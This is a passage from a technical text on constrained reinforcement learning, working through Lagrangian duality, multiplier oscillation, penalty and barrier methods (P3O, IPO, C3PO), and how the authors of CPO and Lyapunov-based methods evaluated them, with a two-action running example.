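L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

For a fixed λ, maximizing L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc. Let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches. A feasible policy has J_C(π) ≤ d, so its value of L is at least its return. D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best feasible return for every λ. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this bound, and the duality gap is the difference between the minimum and the best feasible return.

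Suppose each episode is a single choice between a safe action, with reward 0 and cost 0, and a risky one, with reward 1 and cost 1. The cost limit is 0.4. An agent that takes the risky action with probability p has a return of p and a cost of p, so the best it can do is p = 0.4, for a return of 0.4. The Lagrangian is

L = p − λ(p − 0.4) = (1 − λ)p + 0.4λ.

If λ is below 1, the best response is always to take the risky action, and D(λ) = 1 − 0.6λ. If λ is above 1, the best response is always to take the safe action, and D(λ) = 0.4λ. D is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.4. This is also the best feasible return, so the duality gap is zero.

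An algorithm doesn't know the right price in advance. It improves the policy for the current λ, measures the policy's cost, and then updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. CUP uses the same kind of update in its projection. In theory, the algorithm finds the best policy for each λ before changing the price. Deep methods usually take only a few gradient steps on the policy between price changes.

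### Why the gap is zero

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero, as in the example, for any CMDP with bounded rewards and costs in which some policy is strictly feasible, meaning that its cost is strictly below the limit. The result is surprising because return and cost are not convex functions of the policy, and non-convex problems usually have a gap.

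The reason is easiest to see on a graph where each policy is a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical axis. D(λ) is the height, at cost d, of the lowest line of slope λ that has no point above it. If the upper edge of the set of points had a dent at cost d, there would be a gap between any such line and the best policy. Paternain and colleagues show that the set is convex, so its edge has no dents. If an agent picks one of two policies at random before each episode, its occupancies, return and cost are weighted averages of theirs. Dividing each averaged occupancy μ(s, a) by the total for s, as when recovering a policy from the linear program, gives a single policy with the same occupancies. Every point between two policies therefore also belongs to a policy.

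This argument requires randomized policies. If the agent in the example may use only deterministic ones, the set has two points, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The lines above them are unchanged, so the dual optimum is still 0.4. But the only feasible policy is now the safe action, which has a return of 0, so the gap is 0.4. A designer can unknowingly introduce this problem by training a randomized policy and then deploying a version that always takes the most likely action. With a limit of 0.6, the optimal policy takes the risky action 60% of the time, but the deployed version would take it every time.

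Strict feasibility keeps the optimal multiplier finite. If a policy has a cost of d − m, the optimal multiplier is at most the difference between the optimal return and that policy's return, divided by m. In the example, the safe action has a margin of 0.4 and a return 0.4 below the optimum, so λ is at most 1. Strict feasibility is often a reasonable assumption, since many robots can meet their limit by standing still, but a very small margin allows a very large multiplier.

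### The right price does not identify the policy

At the optimal multiplier, λ = 1, the Lagrangian in the example is 0.4 for every p. The safe action, the risky action and the optimal mixture all maximize it, so finding λ = 1 gives the best return but does not determine which policy achieves it.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is common. For a fixed λ, maximizing the Lagrangian means solving an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. So whenever the constrained problem requires a random policy, the Lagrangian at the optimal λ also has a deterministic maximizer. In the paper's example, an agent must spend at least one third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in another place. At the optimal λ, every policy maximizes the Lagrangian, including one that never visits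 either required region.

### The gap for a neural network

A network can't represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues therefore extend their theorem to what they call an ε-universal parametrization. A family of policies π_θ qualifies if, for every policy π, some parameters θ satisfy

Σₐ |π(a|s) − π_θ(a|s)| ≤ ε in every state s,

with an integral instead of a sum if actions are continuous. The left-hand side is twice the total variation distance, so it lies between 0 and 2. With one constraint, and rewards and costs no larger than B in size, their bound on the dual optimum D_θ for this family is

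J* ≥ D_θ ≥ J* − B(1 + λ_ε)·ε/(1−γ).

J* is the best feasible return over all policies. λ_ε is the optimal multiplier when the limit is tightened by Bε/(1−γ).

The divisor 1 − γ is correct if J is an average per step, but for the discounted totals in the paper it should be (1−γ)². For example, suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it leaves its station and −1 per step afterwards, and every policy satisfies the constraint. If the family contains only policies that take each action with probability at least 0.0005, ε is 0.001. At γ = 0.99, the best possible return is 100 and the best in the family is 90.6, but the printed bound allows a loss of only 0.1. Small errors in the policy therefore matter more than the paper implies, for the same reason that CPO's bound contains (1−γ)². With the corrected divisor, B = 1 and λ_ε = 1, the bound guarantees a loss below 1 only if ε is less than 0.00005.

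Paternain and colleagues title this part of their paper "There is (almost) no price to pay by parametrizing the policies", and cite theorems that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. Those theorems don't give the ε of a particular network. For a robot with continuous states, ε is at least 1 for any network whose output changes continuously with the state. For example, the policy to be approximated might always steer left on one side of a line and right on the other. Near the line, the network gives almost the same action probabilities on both sides, so on one side it gives the wrong action at least half the probability. At γ = 0.99, an ε of 1 makes the bound many times too loose to guarantee anything.

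The definition is stricter than the argument requires. The network only needs to imitate one near-optimal policy that leaves some room under the limit, and such a policy may well be smooth. But that policy isn't known before training, so nobody can measure beforehand how closely the network can match it. Paternain and colleagues also concede that most policy networks aren't universal, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. For example, a bell curve can't represent an even choice between swerving left and swerving right.

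Even a tiny ε would leave the problem at λ = 1. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, a 2024 paper on constrained learning in general, points out that such bounds show only that the dual problem approximates the optimal value, not that its solution is even nearly feasible. The paper then bounds the constraint violation using the smoothness and curvature of the dual function. In the two-action example, D(λ) consists of two straight lines that meet at a corner, so it is neither smooth nor curved.

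### The inner maximum

Evaluating D(λ) requires finding the best policy for that λ. Paternain and colleagues assume that a reinforcement learning algorithm always comes within some δ of the maximum of L. Under this assumption, their convergence theorem bounds the distance between J* and the dual function at the final multiplier. The bound grows with δ, ε and the step size.

Nobody knows δ for a deep network. Training may stop at a local maximum, and calculating how far this falls below the global maximum would require knowing the global maximum. The assumption also limits only the error in L, which doesn't ensure that the policy is safe. When λ is between 0.95 and 1.05 in the example, the values of L for any two policies differ by at most 0.05. A training program that never changed its policy would therefore satisfy the assumption with δ = 0.05 in that range, even if the policy always took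 the risky action.

The paper's experiment shows the effect of both errors in a small grid world, where an agent must reach a goal by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When the program found the exact best path for each λ, the gap effectively vanished. When it took a single policy-gradient step per update of λ, the gap shrank more slowly and only to a neighborhood of zero. Paternain and colleagues also merged neighboring cells, so that the policy had to act the same way in each of them. Coarser policies had larger gaps, and the coarsest policy failed to learn the task. These results agree with the theory, but the policy was a lookup table, so they are weak evidence about δ or ε for a network.

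### What the average satisfies

If an algorithm does find the best response every time, the policies never settle in the two-action example. With η = 0.1 and a starting price of 0.97, they repeat every five rounds:

| Round | λ | Best response | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | risky | 1 |
| 2 | 1.03 | safe | 0 |
| 3 | 0.99 | risky | 1 |
| 4 | 1.05 | safe | 0 |
| 5 | 1.01 | safe | 0 |

The average cost of the five policies equals the limit of 0.4 and their average return is optimal, but none of the five is the optimal policy, and two have a cost of 1, two and a half times the limit.

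The average works out for a simple reason. Each update raises λ by at least η(J_C(π_k) − d), so adding up K updates gives

average of J_C(π_k) ≤ d + (λ_K − λ₀)/(ηK).

As long as λ stays bounded, the average violation shrinks in proportion to 1/K. Starting from λ = 0, the agent in the example takes the risky action 17 times before λ exceeds 1. Its average cost is 0.50 after 100 rounds and 0.41 after 1,000. The inequality behind this rate holds even if the policies aren't best responses, but it requires true costs. If the program underestimates every cost by 0.1, the true average settles at 0.5.

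Theorems on averaged iterates generalize this result. They usually concern a mixture policy, which draws one of the K policies at random and runs it, and they prove that both its return and its cost approach the right values as K grows. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, give two reasons why people don't deploy such mixtures. The first is that the agent has to store every policy. This is a weak objection for a robot, because 1,000 copies of a 9,000-parameter network hold only nine million numbers, though it would matter for a large language model. The second, more serious reason is that the guarantee holds only on average over the draw, so any single policy may violate the limit badly. In the example, a designer who drew one policy from the mixture and installed it would have a 40% chance of getting a robot that takes the risky action every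 time.

### Why averaging weights doesn't help

Deep methods normally deploy the last network. Averaging the parameters of all the networks would also give a single policy, but not one equivalent to the mixture of their policies. Suppose a one-parameter network takes the risky action with probability 1/(1+e^(−θ)), and θ is 10 in the risky rounds and −5 in the safe ones. With two risky rounds for every three safe ones, the mixture has a cost of about 0.40. The average parameter is 1, and a network with θ = 1 takes the risky action 73% of the time, which gives a cost of about 0.73.

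Averaging the weights of two larger networks can also destroy a behavior that both share. For example, a hidden unit with weights of 2 and 5 can have the same effect as one with weights of −2 and −5, but a unit with the average of those weights has no effect.

Averaging the action probabilities in each state avoids both difficulties but is still wrong when episodes have several steps. For example, one warehouse robot might always enter the side aisle but never cut through the forbidden zone, while another never enters the aisle but would always cut through if it did. Both have zero cost, and so does a mixture that picks one of them for each trip. A robot that averages their probabilities enters the aisle on half its trips and cuts through on half of those, or a quarter of all trips. If cutting through takes 100 steps in the zone, each with a cost of 1, its expected cost is 25 per trip.

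### Oscillating multipliers

Gradual policy updates alone don't remove the cycle. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a simpler problem in which one player chooses x to minimize xy and the other chooses y to maximize it. If both follow their gradients, they circle the solution at (0, 0) and drift outwards. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from it grows by 0.5% at every step. The policy also kept oscillating when Lu and colleagues ran a standard primal-dual method for 1,000 rounds on a problem much like the two-action example. The optimal policy in their problem chooses one action 30% of the time and the other 70%.

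With deep networks, the oscillation can be between two very different behaviors. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move forward while keeping its height under a limit. Within a single training run, it alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. The average over several runs looked stable because the runs were at different points in the cycle. Plotting only this average can make the agent appear to meet its limit when hardly any individual policy both meets it and does the task. They also found that the limits in an established benchmark were extreme enough to avoid oscillation, so success there is weak evidence of success at intermediate limits.

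Several papers try to control λ better. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observe that the usual update reacts only to accumulated violations, so they add terms for the present violation and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that includes both updates as special cases. Such controllers can reduce overshoot when the policy changes gradually. But if the policy is always an exact best response, no controller could solve the two-action example, because the best response to every λ except 1 is a single action.

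*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* also changes the objective by adding a quadratic penalty that takes effect as soon as the constraint is violated. In the example, a penalty of ½(p − 0.4)² would change the best response at λ = 0.97 from p = 1 to p = 0.43.

Moskovitz and colleagues make both updates optimistic by doubling the current gradient and subtracting the previous one, which bends the path inwards. They prove that the last policy converges when the algorithm works directly with exact occupancies, and that making only one of the updates optimistic can fail. Their deep version damped the oscillations in their experiments, but they acknowledge having no theory for it.

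### Last-iterate convergence through regularization

Another way to make the last policy converge is to reward randomness. Entropy regularization adds τ times the policy's entropy to the return, and the best response in the two-action example becomes

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(1−λ)/τ)).

This changes smoothly with λ instead of jumping at 1. With τ = 0.1, the best response at λ = 1.04 is p = 0.4, so the correct λ now identifies the correct policy. A larger τ generally lowers the return, because the agent also acts randomly where it shouldn't, but a smaller τ makes the policy more sensitive to λ. If λ is too low by 0.01, the cost is 0.42 at τ = 0.1 and 0.64 at τ = 0.01.

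Lu and colleagues combine this with a second regularizer of weight μ, which pulls λ towards zero. The method then settles where J_C = d + μλ, so with μ = 0.01 the cost in the example would be about 0.41. Both weights must shrink to make the result more accurate. They prove that if the state and action sets are finite, updates are exact and some policy is strictly feasible, a method with one policy update per change in λ gets as close to the optimum as desired. Unlike many earlier proofs, theirs doesn't assume that an episode can start in any state. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 3,200 times as many updates, apart from logarithmic factors, which is the fastest rate they know of for a primal-dual method without that assumption.

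The result extends to log-linear policies, which choose actions using a weighted sum of fixed features. The features must represent the action-values of every policy the algorithm produces, with an error in the worst state and action no larger than about the fourth power of the target. For a target of 0.1, this means about 0.0001, ignoring constants. Earlier results for such policies required the eighth or sixteenth power.

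*Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (2024) both prove last-iterate convergence for what they call general parameterized policies. According to Lu and colleagues, both proofs require the policy to be Fisher non-degenerate, meaning that any small change in the parameters must change the policy by some minimum amount. Log-linear policies fail this condition. Common networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, also fail it, because doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it changes the parameters but not the policy.

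*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) covers continuous states and actions, several constraints, and policies whose noise the designer switches off at deployment. Its theorem assumes weak gradient domination, which roughly means that training can't stall at a poor policy. For a deep network, this again amounts to assuming that training can find the inner maximum. None of these theorems covers an ordinary deep network without a similar assumption, and Lu and colleagues leave general function approximation to future work.

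### Keeping the multiplier running after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept that the policies may never converge, and have the agent itself switch between them. They add λ to the state, so that a single network learns a best response to every value of λ. During deployment, the agent continues to measure its costs and update λ. *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (2024) applies the same idea to teams of agents.

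Their theorem guarantees that the long-run average cost along the agent's actual path stays within the limit with probability 1. The long-run return is at most ηB²/2 below the optimum, where B here is the largest distance between a cost and the limit. In the two-action example, B is 0.6, so with η = 0.1 the loss is at most 0.018. The theorem assumes bounded costs, a strictly feasible policy, exact best responses, and unbiased measurements of each policy's long-run cost. (A variant in the appendix replaces the last assumption with a suitable choice of how long to run each policy.)

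The guarantee on cost can hold even when these assumptions fail. The inequality for the average applies to any policies the agent runs, and during deployment the inequality can use actual costs instead of a critic's estimates. A badly trained network would still meet the limit in the long run if it kept costs low enough once λ was high. This is an advantage over deploying the last network. But λ rises only after the agent has incurred costs, so the method suits a budget for energy or wear much better than a limit on collisions.

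Continuing ordinary primal-dual training after deployment would have a similar effect, but the policy has to relearn its behavior each time the multiplier λ changes. In one of their runs, λ passed the switching point after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. λ kept rising in between, which led to larger temporary violations.

### Zero violation through a tighter limit

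*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) deals with the remaining average violation by training against a stricter limit, d − κ. If the result exceeds this stricter limit by at most κ, it still satisfies the original limit d. With κ = 0.05 in the two-action example, the agent would aim for a cost of 0.35, and its return would fall by 0.05.

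They also avoid the problem of averaging networks. Their algorithm computes a table of occupancies in each round, averages the tables, and converts the result into a single policy. Averaging occupancies is correct, but storing them in a table requires finite sets of states and actions. The proof also assumes strict feasibility and a simulator that can produce a next state for any chosen state and action.

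"Zero violation" here means that the expected cost, averaged over the randomness of training, is within the limit. An individual training run may still produce an infeasible policy. The formula for κ contains a constant that the theory doesn't specify. Bai and colleagues set it to 0.02 for their test on a queue with six states, which, with their other settings, makes κ about 0.0075. The constraint values, averaged over 200 runs, stayed within the limit.

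A deep method can easily adopt the tighter limit, but without the table it loses the average that the theorem relies on. In the two-action example, a limit of 0.35 would reduce the share of rounds in which the agent takes the risky action from 40% to 35%, but the best responses would still alternate between costs of 0 and 1.

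## Penalties in place of constraints, and training that stops early

Primal-dual methods spend much of training searching for the right multiplier for the constraint. A designer can skip the search by choosing a penalty in advance and training the agent on a single objective. The result then depends on the shape of the penalty and on its coefficient, whose correct value the designer seldom knows. It also depends on how long training runs, because the theorems describe the optimum of the penalized objective and training normally stops before reaching it.

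### Fixed, exact and barrier penalties

A fixed penalty applies to all of the agent's cost, so the agent maximizes J(π) − κJ_C(π), where κ is the penalty coefficient. The cost limit d doesn't appear in this objective.

In the two-action example, where p is both the return and the cost, the cost limit is 0.4 and the critical penalty coefficient is 1. The penalized objective is (1 − κ)p, so no fixed coefficient κ makes p = 0.4 the unique optimum. The agent always takes the risky action when κ is 0.9 and never takes it when κ is 1.1.

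An exact penalty charges only for the excess over the limit:

J(π) − κ·max(0, J_C(π) − d).

In the example, this objective rises with p until p reaches 0.4, then changes at a rate of 1 − κ. With a coefficient κ of 0.9, it keeps rising, so the agent still takes the risky action every time. Any coefficient above 1 gives p = 0.4, so the designer no longer has to match the critical value exactly and can choose any larger one.

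A log barrier adds ln(d − J_C(π))/t to the return. This term falls to minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, and a larger t confines its effect to costs nearer the limit. With the barrier, the best p in the example is 0.4 − 1/t.

| Penalty | Objective in the example | Best p |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | p − κp | 1 for κ = 0.9, 0 for κ = 1.1 |
| Exact | p − κ·max(0, p − 0.4) | 1 for κ = 0.9, 0.4 for κ = 1.1 |
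| Squared excess | p − ½κ·max(0, p − 0.4)² | 0.5 for κ = 10, 0.41 for κ = 100 |
| Log barrier | p + ln(0.4 − p)/t | 0.35 for t = 20, 0.38 for t = 50 |

The exact penalty works because its slope jumps at the constraint limit. A squared penalty has almost no slope there, so it barely penalizes small violations. *CSPO* notes that smooth penalties like this one typically match the constrained problem only as the penalty coefficient goes to infinity.

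### Coefficients of 1 and 5 on Ant-Circle

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with fixed penalty coefficients of 1, 5 and 50. In their Ant-Circle task, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay inside a narrower safe region. The robot maximized its reward and incurred very high costs when the coefficient was 1, but at 5 it minimized its cost and never learned to earn any reward.

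This resembles the jump between 0.9 and 1.1 in the example, although the larger coefficient may instead have failed because a heavy penalty early in training can teach a robot to stay still before it has learned to run. The experiment also tested no coefficients between 1 and 5, so a fixed penalty in that range might work.

Such a penalty is easier to find when each increase in cost brings a smaller increase in reward. If the return in the example were √p instead of p, a coefficient of 0.9 would give p = 0.31, 0.7 would give 0.51, and about 0.79 would give 0.4. The designer would still have to find 0.79 by trial and error, and repeat the search whenever the limit changed.

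### P3O: a coefficient larger than an unknown multiplier

In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) add an exact penalty to proximal policy optimization (PPO) and call the combined method P3O. PPO is a standard algorithm that takes many small gradient steps on each batch of data. It removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction, often 20%, from its old value.

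According to their Theorem 1, the penalized problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if κ is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier. Equality isn't enough, since in the example every p from 0.4 to 1 is optimal at κ = 1. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) prove a version that requires κ to be strictly larger. They also assume a concave objective, a convex constraint and at least one strictly feasible point.

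The P3O proof instead assumes that the constrained optimum also optimizes the Lagrangian. This follows from the zero duality gap when all policies are allowed, but it can fail when the policies are limited to those a particular network can represent. If the agent in the example may use only deterministic policies, the dual problem still gives a multiplier of 1. Yet with κ = 1.1, the agent takes the risky action, because it scores 1 − 1.1 × 0.6 = 0.34 and the safe action scores 0. The agent would prefer the safe action only if κ exceeded 1.67.

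Theorem 1 also assumes that the states come from the new policy. The program uses the old policy's states, as CPO does, and Theorem 2 bounds the resulting error in the objective. This bound grows with the coefficient κ, which Theorem 1 requires to be large. For one constraint and κ = 20, the bound is 21 times CPO's slack when both are in units of total return, or about 29,000ε at γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. Neither theorem bounds the cost of the policy that the program produces.

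A large coefficient also makes gradient steps uneven. Suppose a program adjusts p directly and raises it by 0.005 per step while the cost is within the limit. With κ = 20, each step taken while the cost is over the limit lowers p by 0.095, so p cycles between 0.31 and 0.405 and the cost averages about 0.36. With κ = 1.1, p doesn't drop sharply, but the program needs ten steps to undo the same violation.

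Zhang and colleagues describe a schedule that raises κ after every gradient step, up to a ceiling, but the setting they list is a constant κ = 20. They rescale the estimated advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1, and found that one coefficient then gave good results across tasks. But rescaling also changes the multiplier. If the cost advantages vary 30 times as widely as the reward advantages, a multiplier of 1 becomes 30, so κ = 20 is too small, and the algorithm has no step that checks for this.

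Milosevic and colleagues ran P3O with its recommended settings on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. Its mean cost exceeded the limit on two of them. It reached 40.9 on a task where a car has to press buttons, but nearly every method they tried exceeded the limit on that task. On a task where a race car has to drive in circles, P3O had a return of only 0.9 at a cost of 13.1, while CPO had a return of 29.8 at a cost of 23.1. The same penalty coefficient can evidently be much too large for some tasks, though it isn't clear that it was too small for others.

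Their own method, C3PO, keeps the exact penalty but applies it earlier. The penalty starts once an update uses up 5% of the room left under the limit. With exact costs and a starting cost of zero, the agent's cost in the example could be at most 0.02 after one update and 0.36 after 45. The policy's cost approaches the limit from below, without the permanent gap that a barrier leaves. In the tests, C3PO still exceeded the limit on two of the eight tasks.

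### IPO: a barrier around an estimated limit

Interior-point policy optimization (IPO; Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) adds a log barrier to PPO's objective. The barrier in effect penalizes cost with a weight of 1/(t(d − J_C)), which rises as the policy nears the limit d. With t = 20 in the example, the weight reaches the critical value of 1 at a cost of 0.35, where the policy settles.

Their theorem guarantees that, with m constraints, the reward at the barrier problem's optimum is at most m/t below the constrained optimum, provided that the barrier optimum lies strictly inside the limits. In the example, the shortfall is exactly 1/t. In the proof, they infer from a zero gradient that the policy optimizes the Lagrangian, which is valid for a concave problem but not for neural networks in general. Zhang and colleagues raise the more practical objection that IPO needs a feasible policy to start from.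 At p = 0.5, the program would have to take the logarithm of a negative number.

The theorem doesn't account for errors in the cost, and the program can only compute its barrier from the estimated cost. Suppose it underestimates every cost by 0.05. With t = 50, the policy settles at an estimated cost of 0.38 and a true cost of 0.43. With t = 10, the true cost would be 0.35, so a smaller t gives up reward for a margin of safety. The barrier also penalizes cost well below the limit. When Liu and colleagues allowed an average of one bomb per episode in a gathering task, CPO's agent hit about one and IPO's about 0.25, and both got almost as much reward as the unconstrained versions.

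Liu and colleagues found that reward and cost both rise with t, so they choose t by binary search. Each value they try requires some training. They also found that training converges more slowly when t is large, so a run of fixed length may end before the effect of a large t is clear.

The experiments in *CSPO* used a single IPO setting for nine tasks. On eight of them, the typical cost late in training was between 25.6 and 34.7, above the limit of 25. An exact barrier would have given each of these eight policies an infinite penalty.

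### Stopping an update when the policy has moved far enough

"Early stopping" can mean three things in constrained reinforcement learning. In P3O and several similar methods, it means stopping the gradient steps on a batch once the measured KL divergence from the old policy passes a threshold δ.

FOCOPS, the method in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, makes it easy to see what this interrupts. FOCOPS starts from CPO's trust-region problem but solves it over all policies, including those that no network can represent. The solution is

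π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s)·exp((A(s, a) − λA_C(s, a))/η),

where λ is the price on cost and η the price on divergence. A network then learns to imitate π* through gradient steps.

The paper states CPO's worst-case bound for π*, but the agent acts using the network. Even π* satisfies the bound only if η and λ are both optimal for that update. In practice, FOCOPS keeps η fixed, at 1.5 in its best setting, and adjusts λ according to the old policy's cost, much as a primal-dual method does. In the two-action example, if the policy is already at p = 0.4 and λ is 0.5 instead of 1, π* has a cost of 0.48.

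Stopping at δ adds another gap, because the network may not yet match π*. FOCOPS also omits from the gradient any state where the policy has already moved by more than δ. This limits further change in that state, but it also prevents the program from correcting a dangerous change there.

The proof assumes that each update solves its optimization problem, and here that assumption fails. Suppose P3O starts from p = 0.8 in the example. The penalized optimum is 0.4, but with δ = 0.01 the first update stops at about 0.74, and the policy needs about six updates to reach the limit. Small steps are sensible when the data come from the old policy, but Theorem 1 doesn't apply to the intermediate policies.

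*CSPO* proves that over T gradient steps on a batch, the smallest squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/T. If the KL check ends the loop after three steps, T is only three. The result also applies to the policy with the smallest gradient, whereas the algorithm keeps the last policy. When the KL check ends the loop, that last policy has already crossed the threshold, because the check runs after the step.

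### Stopping training before the guarantee applies

A designer can also stop the whole training run early, and in practice every run has a budget. A guarantee that holds only at convergence doesn't cover the policy from a run that ends before converging.

Training budgets are small compared with what the theorems require. *CSPO* proves convergence for an idealized version of its algorithm, with a bound on the number of updates that grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the remaining error. Reducing the error tenfold therefore multiplies the bound by a million. The paper's experiments ran for ten million steps in rounds of 20,000, which allows only 500 updates of the multiplier.

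An unfinished training run can look safe because the agent hasn't learned the task yet. When Achiam and colleagues trained a primal-dual method on Ant-Circle, it roughly satisfied the constraint until the robot learned to run, at around iteration 350. The constraint cost then spiked because the correct multiplier rose faster than the algorithm could adjust its own. Stopping at iteration 300 would have produced a policy that was close to the constraint limit but hadn't learned to run.

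Exact penalties have an advantage here because their coefficient applies in full from the first update, so the agent doesn't have to violate the constraint for a while to raise the coefficient. But the policy still has to reach the penalized optimum before Theorem 1 applies to it.

### Ending an episode at the first violation

Some environments end an episode as soon as the agent violates a constraint. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, a rover crosses a grid with holes in it, and the episode ends if it falls into one. This makes sense if the fall would destroy the rover. But if a real robot would carry on after a violation, ending the episode changes the problem the agent is learning to solve.

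The recorded cost then leaves out everything after the first violation. If the warehouse robot's trip ends at the first of the shortcut's four steps in the zone, the recorded cost is 1. Always taking the shortcut would appear to meet the limit of 1, although its true cost is 4. In the navigation tasks with a limit of 25, the recorded cost could never exceed 1, so every policy would appear to meet the limit.

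Ending the trip also acts as a hidden penalty because it cuts off later rewards. The warehouse robot would never reach the door by the shortcut and would not get the reward of 10, so it would learn to take the detour every time. If it received the 10 on entering the zone, it would learn to take the shortcut every time.

The hidden penalty can become a bonus when an agent loses reward with every step, as Liu and colleagues' rover does. Unless arriving earns enough reward to compensate, falling into a hole after three steps gives a higher return than crossing safely in 20, and only the constraint discourages it. That constraint is weaker than it looks if the program follows the paper's definition of a mean-valued cost, which divides the total cost by the length of the trip. With a cost of 1 for a fall and a limit of 0.01, a rover could fall on one trip in five, always at step 20, and still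 satisfy the constraint.

The CMDP theorems still hold for the shortened episodes, but they no longer apply to the cost the robot will incur in use. As in CSC, J_C becomes the probability of a violation, on which a designer can set a sensible limit. But the robot has no training data from after a violation to help it get out of danger.

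## What the methods' own authors measured

The theorems don't cover the programs that are actually run, so the first evidence for these methods came from their inventors' own experiments, published between 2017 and 2020. These experiments, which mostly used simulated robots and small networks, show that the methods usually had lower constraint costs than their rivals on the chosen tasks. They can't show that a theorem's premises held, because a policy can stay within its limit for other reasons.

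### A grid where the premises hold

One experiment did meet the premises of its method's proof. In 2018, Chow and colleagues tested safe policy iteration on a grid of 25 by 25 cells. A vehicle had to reach a destination while spending an average of at most 5 steps on obstacles, and one move in 20 went in a random direction. The algorithm was given these probabilities and started from the policy with the fewest expected steps on obstacles. The share of cells with obstacles ranged from zero to a half, and the results are averages over 20 trials.

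Safe policy iteration stayed feasible at every obstacle density. Proposition 1 guarantees this, so the result was mainly a test of the code. The returns were more informative, because the algorithm has no optimality guarantee. They were good at every density, whereas four more conservative algorithms hardly improved on the starting policy. Lagrangian methods had near-optimal returns in most settings but began to exceed the limit as the obstacles became denser. On the larger grid of 3,600 cells, safe policy iteration took about 60 rounds, or 25 minutes, while the exact linear program took more than two and a half hours.

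The learned versions, SDQN and SDPI, worked without the transition probabilities. Their input was either the vehicle's position or an image of the map, and the constraint limit was 1 or 5. For position inputs, the networks had three hidden layers of 16, 64 and 32 units. Both methods solved the tasks. The Lagrangian method often got less reward and was more likely to violate the constraint during training, even though Chow and colleagues had chosen its multiplier by an extensive search. Proposition 1 doesn't cover the learned versions, so these results support the Lyapunov constraint only as a useful heuristic.

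### Which cost the curves show

Achiam and colleagues trained CPO on two tasks: running in a circle within a safe region, and gathering apples among bombs. A point robot and a four-legged "ant" did both tasks, and a humanoid did only the first. The policy networks had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. They trained the point robot five times on each task and the other robots ten times. An unconstrained algorithm exceeded the limits, which confirms that the constraints affected the solution.

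Most of the learning curves show the shaped cost C⁺, which CPO constrained, instead of the original cost C. The two can differ greatly. In Ant-Circle, the limit was 10 and the risk network predicted 20 steps ahead. Suppose the ant leaves the safe region for ten steps at a time and the network predicts this perfectly. Ignoring discounting, each excursion has a true cost of 10 and a shaped cost of 39, because the network adds 1 at each of the 20 steps before the ant leaves and at each of the first nine steps outside. A curve at the limit of 10 would then mean a true cost of about 2.6. If the network predicted no risk, the same curve would mean a true cost of 10.

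The paper's best evidence about the original constraint is a separate test that compares the original cost with and without shaping. Achiam and colleagues report that shaping almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, and that CPO nearly satisfied the constraint even without shaping.

CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit in the point robot's two tasks. These tasks also had the most episodes per batch because their episodes were short. There were about 3,300 per batch in the gathering task and 770 to 1,000 in the circle task, compared with about 200 for the ant and 50 for the humanoid. This is consistent with sampling error mattering in practice, but the point robot is also much easier to control, so either or both could explain the result.

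The curves are also averages over training runs. If eight of ten runs had a cost of 5 and the other two had a cost of 30, the average would be 10. Even when the runs have similar costs, a cost that fluctuates evenly around the limit is above it half the time. CPO used no shaping in the point robot's gathering task, so such small violations there would violate the original constraint.

### The same tasks with looser limits

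In their 2019 paper, Chow and colleagues reused three of these tasks, with ten runs per task and policy networks of 100 and 50 units. They added a task in which HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, should keep its speed below 1. The constraint allows the robot to exceed that speed for up to 50 steps in a 200-step episode.

They combined their methods with PPO and with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that can reuse old experience. In the gathering tasks, their limits on the number of bombs were far looser than CPO's:

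| Task | Bombs on the map | CPO paper | Lyapunov, PPO | Lyapunov, DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Gather | 8 | 0.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ant-Gather | 8 | 0.2 | 5 | 10 |

If each bomb counts once, no policy could exceed a limit of 10 on a map with eight bombs. But Chow and colleagues report that the unconstrained agents violated the constraints in their tasks, so the description of Ant-Gather probably differs from the program.

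They also changed the reward. In the CPO paper, hitting a bomb affected only the cost. Here it also took 10 points off the point robot's reward and 20 off the ant's, so even an agent that ignored the constraint had a reason to avoid bombs. The results from the two papers therefore aren't comparable, even though the tasks have the same names.

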